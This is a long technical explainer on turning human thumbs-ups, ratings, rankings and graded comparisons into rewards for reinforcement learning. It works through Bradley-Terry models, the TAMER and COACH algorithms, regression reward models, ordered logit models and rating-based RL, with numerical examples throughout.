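# Turning human ratings and rankings into integer rewards

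## What ratings and rankings tell a learning system

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system, called the agent, acts, receives a number for what it did, and changes its behaviour to get larger numbers later. In the classic version, a programmer writes the rule that produces those numbers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they come from people who judge what the agent did. Many early applications of RLHF were in video games and control problems such as simulated robots. It became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with it.

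The algorithm needs one real number for each piece of behaviour, but people usually give judgements such as a thumbs-up, "4 out of 5", or a ranking of three answers. A developer therefore has to choose a rule for converting judgements into rewards, and two reasonable rules can lead the system to learn different behaviour from the same judgements.

### States, actions and returns

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) introduces its vocabulary with the example of a thermostat. The state is the current room temperature, and the action is to switch the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of a 70°F target and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, such as "heater on below 70°F, off otherwise". A trajectory is the record of every state and action while the policy runs for a period of time.

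The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, often with later rewards counting for less. In the notation that Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues use in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a trajectory $\tau$ of $H$ steps has the return

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h R(s_h, a_h)$$

where $s_h$ and $a_h$ are the state and action at step $h$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, rewards of 1, 0 and 1 add up to 1 + 0 + 0.81 = 1.81. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return, meaning the average return over all the trajectories that the policy might produce.

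A chatbot is usually a simpler case. The prompt is the state, and the whole answer counts as a single action that receives a single reward, so the return equals the reward.

It is easy to write a rule that scores room temperature but hard to write one that scores an answer for helpfulness, and a rule that is nearly right can still produce very bad behaviour. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) describes an agent that drove a boat in a race. Hitting certain targets along the track earned more reward than anything else, so the agent learned to do that instead of heading for the finish. Asking people for their judgements is appealing because they can often recognise good behaviour that they could not define.

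### Two routes from judgement to reward

The most direct method is to give the person's numerical rating to the learning algorithm as its reward. Some designers add the rating to a reward that the environment already supplies, and others make it the only reward. Either way, someone has to keep giving ratings throughout training. Kaufmann and colleagues consider this impractical in most cases because the person must judge at least once per episode, learning stalls while the algorithm waits for each judgement, and people find it hard to give numerical rewards consistently. Reaction time also causes a problem that Arzate Cruz and Igarashi discuss as credit assignment. By the time the person gives a score, the agent has taken further actions, so the score might apply to one recent action or to the whole sequence.

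The longer route uses a reward model. People judge a sample of behaviour, a developer trains a model to predict those judgements, and the model then scores the agent's later behaviour. For a chatbot, the reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and an answer. Lambert gives the quantities for InstructGPT, the OpenAI system whose training method ChatGPT largely inherited. Its reward model learned from comparisons of answers to about 33,000 prompts, then scored answers to about 31,000 prompts during the reinforcement learning stage. This saves a lot of human labour, but the agent now maximises a prediction of what people would say, including any errors in that prediction.

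### The forms of feedback

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a wool jumper, and the chatbot drafts three answers, A, B and C. A person could judge them in any of these ways.

| Form | What the person does | Example of a record | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary feedback on one item | Clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down on A | good | A alone |
| Binary feedback on a pair | Picks the better of A and B | A | A relative to B |
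| Rating | Marks A on a scale from 1 to 5 | 4 | A alone |
| Ranking | Puts all three in order | B, A, C | each relative to the others |
| Graded comparison | Picks the better of A and B and marks by how much, from -3 to +3 | +2 for A | A relative to B |
| Continuous feedback | Drags a slider from "useless" to "perfect" for A | 0.73 | A alone |

The levels of a rating scale usually carry descriptions. In Lambert's example, a 5 is an answer that is correct, clear and notably helpful, a 3 is acceptable but nothing special, and a 1 is incorrect or unhelpful. Some graded comparisons have five points with a tie in the middle, while Anthropic's early work on Claude used eight, an even number that forces a choice. Anthropic then trained its reward model only on which answer was preferred, not on how strongly. A slider can also run from "A is much better" to "B is much better", which makes the feedback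 both continuous and relative. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites such an experiment by Wilde and colleagues, but cautions that the designer then needs a more elaborate model of how each annotator responds.

A graded comparison such as "+2 for A" records how strongly a person prefers A to the other answer, not whether A is any good. It is easy to mistake for a rating because the dataset stores both as one small whole number. If both answers would ruin the jumper, the person still prefers the one that ruins it less. A rating of 1 for each would have recorded that both answers were bad.

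Developers can turn ratings into comparisons. Lambert describes how this was done for UltraFeedback, a dataset of machine-generated judgements, by pairing the highest-rated answer to each prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. Developers cannot recover ratings from a ranking without further assumptions, because the ranking "B, A, C" is compatible with ratings of 5, 4, 3 and also with 2, 1, 1 if the person broke a tie. Even so, comparisons are more common in training. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reason, which is an assumption that people find relative judgements easier than absolute scores.

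### The Bradley-Terry model

Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) stress in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that a click or a slider position is only a measurement. Someone must translate it into a form that can update a reward model. For ratings, the obvious translation is squared error. If the person gave a 4 and the reward model predicted 3.2, the error is 0.8 and the loss is 0.64. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss.

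Comparisons contain no target number, so they need a model of how people choose. Nearly everyone uses one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each item has a hidden score $r$, and that the chance of a person preferring A to B depends on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any difference into a probability. The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made:

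$$L = -\ln \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Suppose the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1. From this difference of 1, it predicts a 0.73 chance that a person picks A. The loss is -ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the person picks A, and -ln 0.27, or 1.31, if the person picks B. The slope of the loss with respect to the score difference has size 0.27 if the person picks A and 0.73 if the person picks B, so a surprising choice changes the two scores more than an expected one.

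Scores of 102 and 101 would have given the same probabilities and losses, because only the difference enters the formula. The zero point of a Bradley-Terry reward is therefore arbitrary, but the size of the gap depends on how often people disagree. If 73 per cent of people prefer A, the best-fitting gap is 1. At 90 per cent it is 2.2, and at 99 per cent it is 4.6. If everyone prefers A, no finite gap fits best, because a wider one always lowers the loss. In practice the gap stays finite because the reward model has to fit many other items at once and because developers commonly train it for a single pass over the data, so part of the gap's size is an artefact of the training recipe.

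Agreement among raters is an odd measure of how far apart two answers are in quality. A hundred people may all prefer A to B because A has one fewer typo, or because B recommends using bleach on wool. Their choices look the same in either case.

When people compare trajectories instead of single answers, each $r$ in the formula becomes a return, the sum of the rewards along a trajectory. The fitted model can then assign a reward to every step. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the developer fits the model to predict comparisons but then uses it to train an agent, and that this mismatch can lead to poor policies.

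### Order and distance

In 1946 the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens proposed a classification of measurement scales that statisticians still use and argue over. Two of its types, ordinal and interval scales, matter here. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the values has meaning. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, since second place may be a second behind first or an hour behind. On an interval scale, equal differences between values mean equal differences in the thing measured. Degrees Celsius form an interval scale, since the step from 10 to 15 is as large as the step from 20 to 25.

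A rating of 5 means a better answer than a rating of 4, but it is much less clear whether the step from 4 to 5 is as large as the step from 1 to 2. A reinforcement learning algorithm depends on the sizes of these steps because expected return is an average.

Suppose people rate two policies from 1 to 10. Policy A always scores 5, while policy B scores 1 half the time and 10 half the time. B's mean is 5.5, so an algorithm that maximises mean reward learns B, the riskier policy. If the top level is relabelled 8 instead of 10, every item keeps its place in the order and the raters' judgements don't change, but B's mean falls to 4.5 and the algorithm learns A. The two means are equal when the top label is 9, so any higher label favours B and any lower one favours A. If the scale is ordinal, nothing in the raters' judgements makes 10 a better label than 8, so whoever chose the labels determines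 which policy the algorithm learns.

On an interval scale, this problem mostly disappears. Relabelling can only stretch and shift the scale, replacing each value $v$ with $av + b$, where $a$ is positive. Every mean changes in the same way, so the highest mean stays the highest. The exception is a task in which trajectories differ in length, because a shift adds $b$ once per step and so changes the incentive to keep going. Kaufmann and colleagues mention agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards.

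One response is to count wins instead of averaging. Joppen and Fürnkranz (2019), in *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search*, did this for a planning method that tries out many possible continuations of a game and normally averages their scores. In a small example of theirs, one action earns 0.1, 1 and 0.1 in three trials, and another earns 0.3, 0.35 and 0.25. The first has the higher mean, 0.4 against 0.3, but a random trial of the second beats a random trial of the first two times out of three. Their motivating example is a platform game in which jumping a gap usually helps but occasionally kills the character. The few deaths lower the average for jumping, so the standard method often leaves the character standing still. They argue that any assignment of numbers to ordinal levels is arbitrary and biases the result.

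*Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning* (Zap, Joppen and Fürnkranz, 2019) gives a medical example. If a cured patient scores +1 and a dead one scores -10, eleven cures outweigh one death. A designer who finds this unacceptable can increase the penalty, but with any finite penalty, enough cures will still outweigh a death.

Counting wins has a serious flaw too, because it ignores how much better or worse one outcome is than another. For example, a drug that shortens a cold by an hour in 70 per cent of patients and kills the other 30 per cent beats no treatment 70 per cent of the time. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* makes the related claim that comparison-based feedback in general leads to policies with high median performance but not necessarily high average performance. Counting wins can also fail to give an answer, as in the relabelling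 example, where B beats A exactly half the time. Joppen and Fürnkranz themselves acknowledge that the right criterion depends on the problem.

A Bradley-Terry reward model also doesn't determine by itself whether A or B scores higher. If every rater ranks the best answer above the middling one and the middling one above the worst, then any rewards that increase from worst to best with wide enough gaps fit the comparisons almost perfectly, and either A or B can come out ahead depending on which rewards the model learns.

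A developer who wants to average ratings needs to decide whether to treat each number as a quantity, the name of an ordered category, or a clue to a hidden score that a statistical model has to recover. Researchers have defended all three views. Their arguments also depend on how consistently people use a scale, because a lenient rater may give an answer a 7 while a harsh rater gives the same answer a 5, and an algorithm that receives only the numbers will treat them as different. Even if graded ratings carry information that a thumbs-up lacks, researchers still need to find out whether systems trained on them behave any better.

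## Using the score itself as the reward

The simplest approach is to treat a rating as a quantity that the learning algorithm should maximise. The developer then needs no model of how people choose between two answers, and keeps a record of how good the rater thinks each answer is on its own, which a comparison leaves out. The rater also needs only one item to judge. This is especially useful when someone trains a robot as it moves, because the robot takes one action and the rater never sees where the other actions would have led.

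Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, add that scoring a behavior takes less skill than demonstrating it. For example, someone who cannot fly a helicopter can still tell a good flight from a bad one.

Treating the score as a quantity doesn't settle what it measures. Suppose a trainer presses +1 as a robot turns towards a ball. The +1 could be a reward to add to later rewards, a judgment that turning was the right choice in the long run, or a sign that the robot did better than usual. Two well-known algorithms, TAMER and COACH, both learn from the number itself but are based on different interpretations of it.

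### TAMER: predict the score, then act on the prediction

Knox and Stone's TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) learns a function $\hat H(s,a)$ that predicts the score a trainer would give for action $a$ in state $s$. At each time step, if the trainer has given a score $h$, the agent calculates the error $h - \hat H(s,a)$ and adjusts $\hat H$ to reduce it. For example, if the prediction was 0.2 and the trainer gave 1, the error is 0.8, and a lookup table with a step size of 0.1 would raise the prediction to 0.28. The agent then predicts a score for every action available in its new state and takes the action with the highest prediction.

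A TAMER agent picks the action it predicts the trainer would score highest now, without adding up future scores. Knox and Stone reason that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects before scoring it. Setting the discount factor to zero in this way turns a reinforcement learning problem into a much easier one of ordinary prediction.

Reaction time is still a problem in fast tasks. In Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car rocks between two hills to build momentum, the agent acts about every 0.15 seconds. Knox and Stone assumed that a key press refers to something between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier, with every moment in that window equally likely. If the press comes at the end of a step, that step gets no credit, the one before it gets 25 per cent, and the two before that get 37.5 per cent each.

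In their Tetris experiment, nine people trained agents with one key for praise and another for criticism. The agents cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game. The nearest competitor that Knox and Stone list cleared 5 by then and needed about 120 games to reach 50. Some other methods learned nothing in their first 500 games but eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, so training on human scores was faster at first but did not lead to the best final performance. *Deep TAMER* (2017) extended the method to high-dimensional inputs and tested it on a bowling video game. After 15 minutes of training, all nine agents could match or beat the average score of the people who had trained them.

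A TAMER agent uses its predictions of the human's scores only to find the best action in the current state, so it would behave the same way if all the predictions were doubled or increased by 3. The sizes of the scores still affect learning, because the model averages conflicting scores.

### COACH: the score as an advantage

TAMER works best if a trainer gives the same action the same score throughout training. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers instead raise their standards as the agent improves, but had not tested this. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested it with a virtual dog that had to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones.

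Each participant was told that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and in the first two rounds the dog behaved accordingly. In the third round, every dog took the same "alright" route, which avoided the green squares but was longer than necessary. Participants scored each step with a slider that ran from -50 to 50. The mean score for the first step of this route was positive if the dog had previously been bad (+9.8), but negative if it had been alright (-18.3) or good (-10.8).

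COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) therefore treats the score as an advantage, which measures how much better an action is than what the agent usually does in that state:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Here $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its current policy $\pi$, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return if it follows $\pi$ from $s$ onward. Suppose three actions lead to returns of 1, 4 and 6. If the agent nearly always picks the worst one, $V$ is about 1 and the middle action has an advantage of +3. Once the agent learns to pick the best one, $V$ is about 6 and the middle action has an advantage of -2. The advantage of the best action falls from +5 to 0, which fits the common observation that trainers give less feedback as an agent improves.

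The dog experiment only partly supports this interpretation. A dog that was alright before and is alright now has done no better or worse than usual, so its advantage should be zero, but participants gave it clearly negative scores. The "alright" and "good" groups also did not differ significantly. People seem to judge an action against both the agent's past behaviour and the behaviour they want.

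COACH has no model that predicts scores. It uses each score $f$ to adjust the parameters $\theta$ of the policy directly:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \, f \, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(s,a)$$

The gradient is the direction that makes the action more likely, and $\alpha$ is a learning rate. A positive score moves the policy in that direction and a negative one moves it the opposite way. A score of 4 moves it four times as far as a score of 1.

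MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, using a game controller that could send feedback of -1, +1 or +4. The robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. One of the researchers did all the training, so the result is weak evidence of how well ordinary users could train the robot.

In this test, a score of +4 was larger than +1 and also had more effect on earlier actions. COACH keeps a fading record of recent actions so that a score can also affect earlier decisions, and the researchers made that record fade more slowly for +4. After one second, an action kept about 21 per cent of its weight for a score of +1 and over 99 per cent for +4. The trainer used +4 to reward a whole sequence, such as turning to a cylinder, approaching it and stopping, but nobody had measured whether the sequence was four times as good as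 a single correct turn.

The same researchers found a case in which praise made TAMER less likely to repeat a correct action. They trained the robot to stay still near a ball with many rapid rewards, which added up to a large score. Later, when the robot correctly stayed still, they gave it a single +1, and it started to move. TAMER had predicted a much larger score, so it lowered its prediction for staying until the prediction for moving was higher. In COACH, any positive score makes the action more likely.

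COACH can settle on the wrong policy because it leaves out the discount factor, according to *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021). It gives a score at step 10 as much weight as a score at the start, even when the task discounts later rewards. The paper's variant, E-COACH, multiplies each update by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $t$ is the step number. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a score at step 10 gets 35 per cent of the weight of one at the start.

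E-COACH provably converges whether the trainer's score is a one-step reward, an advantage, or 1 for the right action and 0 for any other. This is useful because a designer rarely knows which of these a trainer will give. But the proof assumes a consistent trainer, and it guarantees only convergence to a policy that small changes can't improve, which may not be the best policy.

Tests of these two algorithms aren't good evidence that a ten-point score can be used directly as the reward. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) note in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”* that researchers have mostly tested both with two or three values. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which adapts COACH to deep learning, allows only -1, 0 and 1, so the score determines the direction of the update but not its size.

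### Four ways to use "5 out of 10"

Suppose a person rates a robot's action 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. A developer could pass any of these numbers to the algorithm:

| Treatment | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 5 | 5 |
| Midpoint subtracted | 5 - 5 | 0 |
| Rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 5 / 10 | 0.5 |
| Standardised, for a rater with mean 7 and spread 2 | (5 - 7) / 2 | -1 |
| Standardised, for a rater with mean 4 and spread 2 | (5 - 4) / 2 | +0.5 |

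The spread here is the standard deviation of that person's ratings.

In COACH, a raw score of 5 makes the action much more likely, 0 leaves the policy unchanged, and -1 makes the action less likely. TAMER skips its update when the score is 0, on the assumption that the trainer has stopped paying attention, so it would discard a deliberate rating of "average".

Raw scores can also stop a TAMER agent from exploring. Knox and Stone let the agent always take the action with the highest predicted score because criticism eventually lowers a bad action's score below the alternatives. If every rating is positive and untried actions start with a prediction of 0, even a rating of 2 out of 10 can give a bad action a higher predicted score than anything the agent hasn't tried.

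Subtracting the midpoint solves this if raters think of 5 as neutral, but many don't. Someone used to school marks or online reviews may think of 5 out of 10 as a failure, and subtracting the midpoint would turn their mild criticism into a reward of 0.

When ratings are the only source of reward, rescaling is the least harmful way to adjust them because it leaves the best policy unchanged. The developer may still have to change the learning rate. If the environment also supplies a reward, rescaling changes how much the human ratings count relative to that reward.

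When Yu and colleagues asked 45 people to rate the same clips of a robot from 0 to 10, average ratings differed widely from person to person. Standardising the scores, by subtracting each person's mean and dividing by their spread, corrects for lenient and harsh raters. The same researchers' STEADY filter goes further than standardising by estimating which scores a person meant as praise.

But standardising assumes that everyone rated material of about the same quality. If one person saw only terrible answers, the least terrible of them gets a positive reward, and the developer loses the absolute information that made ratings attractive. If the developer keeps updating the mean during training, it rises as the agent improves, and an action that once earned a positive reward can earn a negative one. COACH assumes that trainers do something close to this on their own.

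### Why the zero point matters

Which score counts as zero can decide whether an agent finishes its task when the algorithm adds up rewards. Suppose a robot that is meant to dock with its charger can either wander for ten steps, each of which the trainer scores 2 out of 10, or dock in one step, which the trainer scores 10. Without discounting, wandering earns 20 and docking earns 10, so the robot learns to wander. If the developer subtracts 5 from every score, wandering earns -30 and docking earns 5, so the robot learns to dock.

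Subtracting $c$ from every score takes $10c$ from the long episode and $c$ from the short one. The two totals are equal when $20 - 10c = 10 - c$, or $c \approx 1.1$. For any larger $c$, docking earns the higher total.

Subtracting too much causes the opposite mistake. Suppose careful driving scores 4 on each of ten steps and 10 on a final step, while an immediate crash ends the episode with a score of 3. The raw totals are 50 and 3. Subtracting 5 from every score changes the totals to -5 and -2, so the robot learns to crash.

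The wandering problem is likely because people tend to give more positive reward than negative. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) examined 46 people who had trained agents in Tetris and Mountain Car. All but one had given more positive reward than negative in total, and the exception had given equal amounts. Even people whose Tetris agents could barely clear a line were positive overall.

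If a loop of actions earns positive reward on balance, an agent that values the future highly can do better by repeating the loop than by reaching the goal, because the goal ends the episode and the agent earns no more reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, a loop that averages only 0.5 per step is worth $0.5 / (1 - 0.99) = 50$. Knox and Stone call such a loop a positive circuit. They ran a learning algorithm with no discounting on the reward model from each of the 19 Mountain Car trainers. All 19 agents had the worst possible performance, and each collected more predicted human reward than when it considered only the next reward.

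Those trainers had originally worked with short-sighted agents and might have scored far-sighted ones differently. So Knox and Stone ran a second experiment in which 42 people trained agents in real time in a small maze, with discount factors from 0 to 1. People adapted, and most gave more criticism than praise at discount factors of 0.99 and 1, but agents that gave more weight to the future still succeeded less often. At the end, 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one positive circuit.

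Shifting the scores until they are all negative would always give the agent a reason to finish, but Knox and Stone rejected this remedy because it works only if every possible ending is a success. A trainer could no longer teach the agent that some endings, such as falling down the stairs, are worse than carrying on.

They instead changed the task so that the agent went back to the start after reaching the goal and kept earning rewards. It therefore no longer lost future rewards by finishing. In an endless task like this, adding $c$ to every reward adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to the return of every policy, so the best policy stays the same. In a new experiment, discount factors from 0 to 0.99 led to roughly equal success.

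Some far-sighted agents could also adapt when Knox and Stone blocked the usual path. Of the 19 agents that had learned the task with a discount factor of 0.99, 9 found another way to the goal, while none of those trained with a factor below 0.9 did. But the remedy depends on good planning. In the small maze, the agent could recalculate the value of every location many times per second. When it recalculated mainly the values of nearby locations, as it would have to in a larger task, success fell sharply. Knox and Stone suspect that positive scores were again the cause, because they made places the agent had already visited look better than places whose values were still zero.

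### Regression reward models for language models

A chatbot that receives one reward per answer avoids the episode-length problem, because every trajectory has one step and adding a constant to every reward changes every return equally. Using ratings directly as rewards is therefore less risky in this setting. The usual method is to train a regression reward model, which learns to predict the rating itself.

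Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets are a prominent source of ratings for this purpose. Annotators rate each answer from 0 to 4 on five attributes, namely helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The reward model has one numerical output per attribute, and training minimises the squared error summed over all of them:

$$L = \sum_k (\hat y_k - y_k)^2$$

where $y_k$ is the human rating for attribute $k$ and $\hat y_k$ is the prediction.

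A model trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the mean rating. If half the annotators give an answer 0 and the other half give it 4, the model learns to predict 2, so the answer gets the same reward as one that everyone found mediocre and rated 2.

To get a single reward, the developer combines the predictions with a weight $w_k$ for each attribute:

$$r = \sum_k w_k \hat y_k$$

Suppose answer A has predicted scores of 4 for helpfulness, 3 for correctness and 4 for verbosity, while answer B has 3, 3 and 1. With weights of 1, 1 and 0, A gets a reward of 7 and B gets 6. If the developer decides that verbosity is a fault and changes its weight to -0.5, A drops to 5 and B to 5.5, so B now ranks higher. No annotator has to rate anything again, but the developer has made a value judgement that none of the annotators made. The new weights also mean that a one-point gain in helpfulness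 always offsets two extra points of verbosity, whether the gain takes the answer from useless to poor or from good to excellent.

A predicted rating is meaningful on its own, unlike a Bradley-Terry reward, which is meaningful only relative to the rewards of other answers. A developer can discard every answer with a predicted correctness below 2, even if it is the best in its batch. Experiments are needed to show whether chatbots trained with predicted ratings are any better than ones trained on comparisons.

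### Unequal gaps

The main objection to using scores as rewards is that ratings may be only ordinal, in which case averaging them can favour the wrong system. Yu and colleagues give the example that a person may feel that the distance from 5 to 7 differs from the distance from 3 to 5.

None of the treatments in the table above can fix this. Subtracting the midpoint turns 3, 5 and 7 into -2, 0 and 2, and rescaling turns them into 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Standardising also shifts and stretches the whole scale evenly, so the two gaps stay equal even if the rater didn't mean them to be.

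Defenders of regression can reply that ratings don't have to be perfect to be useful. Raters who have trained on the same examples and written descriptions are more likely to mean the same thing by a 3. Averaging ratings from several raters reduces random error. If individual ratings of an answer are typically off by one point and the errors are independent, the mean of four ratings is typically off by half a point. Some uses also need only the order of the ratings. A developer who generates ten answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest predicted rating doesn't need the gaps between points on the scale to be equal, as long as the predictions are accurate.

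But averaging cannot remove a distortion that all the raters share. If everyone treats the step from 3 to 5 as much larger than the step from 5 to 7, the average of a thousand ratings will have the same uneven spacing. Training the raters helps only if the written descriptions of the levels are evenly spaced. The reply is therefore most convincing when a system chooses between answers of clearly different quality, and least convincing when it weighs a small chance of a terrible answer against a slightly better typical one.

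## Treating the score as an ordered category

If ratings are only ordinal, one answer rated 4 out of 5 may be nearly a 5, while another is barely better than a 3. Each rating is a category that covers a range of quality, so the developer has to infer the reward instead of using the rating directly.

Treating the score as an ordered category allows the categories to have different widths, unlike regression on the ratings. *Cumulative link models for deep ordinal classification* (2019) assumes that ordered labels carry no information about the distance between them, and puts a statistical model of the categories on top of a neural network.

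A reinforcement learning algorithm still needs rewards that it can add and average, so the standard models estimate the distances between levels from inconsistencies in people's ratings. If people often waver between 3 and 4 when rating the same answer, its quality is probably close to the boundary between those levels.

### From hidden quality to a level

The usual model is the ordered logit, also known as the proportional odds model. Suppose an answer has a hidden quality $r$, which will serve as its reward. Each time someone judges the answer, they form an impression

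$$z = r + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise from mood, attention or taste. A scale with $m$ levels has $m-1$ thresholds, $\alpha_1 < \alpha_2 < \dots < \alpha_{m-1}$, and the person gives level $j$ if the impression falls between $\alpha_{j-1}$ and $\alpha_j$. The bottom level has no lower limit and the top level has no upper one, so $\alpha_0 = -\infty$ and $\alpha_m = \infty$. *On the Structure of Ordered Latent Trait Models* (2019) describes the response as a coarser version of the hidden variable.

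The impression is at or below $\alpha_j$ exactly when the noise is at or below $\alpha_j - r$. If the noise follows a logistic distribution, the chance of this is $\sigma(\alpha_j - r)$, with the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley-Terry model. That is the chance of level $j$ or anything lower. Subtracting the chance of a lower level leaves the chance of level $j$ itself:

$$P(Y = j) = \sigma(\alpha_j - r) - \sigma(\alpha_{j-1} - r)$$

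For example, take a five-level scale with thresholds at -3, -1, 1 and 3, and an answer with $r = 0.5$.

| Level | Range of impressions | Probability | Loss if the person gives this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below -3 | 0.03 | 3.53 |
| 2 | -3 to -1 | 0.15 | 1.88 |
| 3 | -1 to 1 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 1 to 3 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| 5 | above 3 | 0.08 | 2.58 |

The loss is the negative logarithm of the observed rating's probability, as it was for comparisons. Training adjusts the reward model and the thresholds together to make the observed ratings more probable. If people rarely use level 4 for answers that otherwise get a mixture of 3s and 5s, the fitted thresholds around level 4 move closer together. *Ordinal Non-negative Matrix Factorization for Recommendation* (2020) does the same for recommender systems, where the hidden quality is how well an item suits a user.

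Several ratings of one answer can give a finer estimate of its quality than the rating levels alone. With the thresholds above, three ratings of 3 give a best-fitting quality of 0, the middle of level 3's range. Two 3s and a 4 give about 0.65.

If the scale has only two levels, there is one threshold $\alpha$, and the chance of a thumbs-up is $\sigma(r - \alpha)$. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the threshold in place of a rival answer's reward. Models of graded comparisons instead put several thresholds on the difference between two answers' rewards. Adding 10 to every reward and every threshold doesn't change any probability, so the zero point is as arbitrary as in Bradley-Terry. But the thresholds give each reward an absolute meaning. For example, an answer with a reward above the highest threshold is more likely than not to get the top rating.

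The ordered logit replaces the assumption of equal gaps with an assumption about noise. It measures every distance relative to the spread of $\varepsilon$, which it assumes is the same for terrible and excellent answers. *Logistic Multidimensional Data Analysis for Ordinal Response Variables* (2024) describes logistic noise as the default choice. *The Geometry of Existence and Uniqueness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2026) notes that normally distributed noise gives a closely related model, the ordered probit. Either noise assumption can be wrong, because an answer that half the raters love and half hate has far more spread than one that everybody finds dull.

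The ordered logit assumes that raising $r$ by 1 multiplies the odds of passing each threshold by the same factor, about 2.7. Data can contradict this assumption. If better answers pass the low thresholds much more often but the high ones hardly more often, the model doesn't fit. By contrast, testing the claim that a 4 is as far from a 3 as from a 5 requires first adopting some model of this kind.

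### Rating-based reinforcement learning

In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2024) used ordered categories to train simulated robots. A person watches one short clip at a time and puts it in one of $n$ classes, numbered from 0 to $n-1$. Four classes might be "very bad", "bad", "good" and "very good". They used ratings partly because a choice between two clips conveys at most one bit of information.

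The reward model predicts a reward for each step of a clip, which gives the clip a predicted return $\hat R$. To put the returns on a common scale, White and colleagues subtract the lowest predicted return among all the rated clips and divide by the range:

$$\tilde R(\sigma) = \frac{\hat R(\sigma) - \min \hat R}{\max \hat R - \min \hat R}$$

Here $\sigma$ stands for a clip, not the logistic function. The worst clip, according to the reward model, now has a return of 0 and the best has a return of 1.

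In the ordered logit, training finds the boundaries between classes. White and colleagues instead sort the clips by predicted return and place the boundaries so that each class contains as many clips as the person put in it. Suppose the person rated ten clips and put 4, 3, 2 and 1 of them in the four classes, from lowest to highest, and that the sorted returns are 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.50, 0.70, 0.80 and 1. The lowest boundary goes halfway between the fourth and fifth clips, at 0.25, and the others go at 0.60 and 0.90.

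The reward model's classes only have to match the rater's classes in size. The method therefore adapts to harsh and lenient raters. If someone calls eight clips out of ten "very bad", the bottom class holds eight clips. The model may still put the wrong clips in a class, and training has to correct that.

With boundaries $\bar R_0 = 0, \bar R_1, \dots, \bar R_n = 1$, the probability that the person puts a clip in class $i$ is

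$$Q(i) = \frac{e^{-k(\tilde R - \bar R_i)(\tilde R - \bar R_{i+1})}}{\sum_{j=0}^{n-1} e^{-k(\tilde R - \bar R_j)(\tilde R - \bar R_{j+1})}}$$

The product in the exponent is negative when the return lies between a class's two boundaries and positive when it lies outside them. The minus sign reverses the product's sign, so the class containing the return gets the highest probability. The constant $k$ represents how reliable the person is.

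With four classes of equal width, a return of 0.6 and $k = 30$, the exponent for "good" (0.5 to 0.75) is $-30 \times 0.1 \times (-0.15) = 0.45$.

| Class | Range | Exponent | Probability | Loss if the person chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, very bad | 0 to 0.25 | -6.30 | 0.001 | 7.0 |
| 1, bad | 0.25 to 0.5 | -1.05 | 0.17 | 1.8 |
| 2, good | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| 3, very good | 0.75 to 1 | -1.80 | 0.08 | 2.5 |

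"Bad" is more likely than "very good" because 0.6 is closer to the boundary at 0.5 than to the one at 0.75. With $k = 100$, the probability of "good" would rise to 0.99.

The loss in the last column, again a negative logarithm, is called the cross-entropy. Training reduces its sum over all the clips.

The formula is closer to the ordered logit than it looks. When we compare two neighbouring classes, the squared terms cancel and leave

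$$\frac{Q(i+1)}{Q(i)} = e^{k(\bar R_{i+2} - \bar R_i)(\tilde R - \bar R_{i+1})}$$

Two neighbouring categories are equally likely when the return is at the boundary between them, and the odds change exponentially with the return's distance from it. In the example, the return is 0.1 above the boundary between "bad" and "good", so "good" is $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5, times as likely as "bad".

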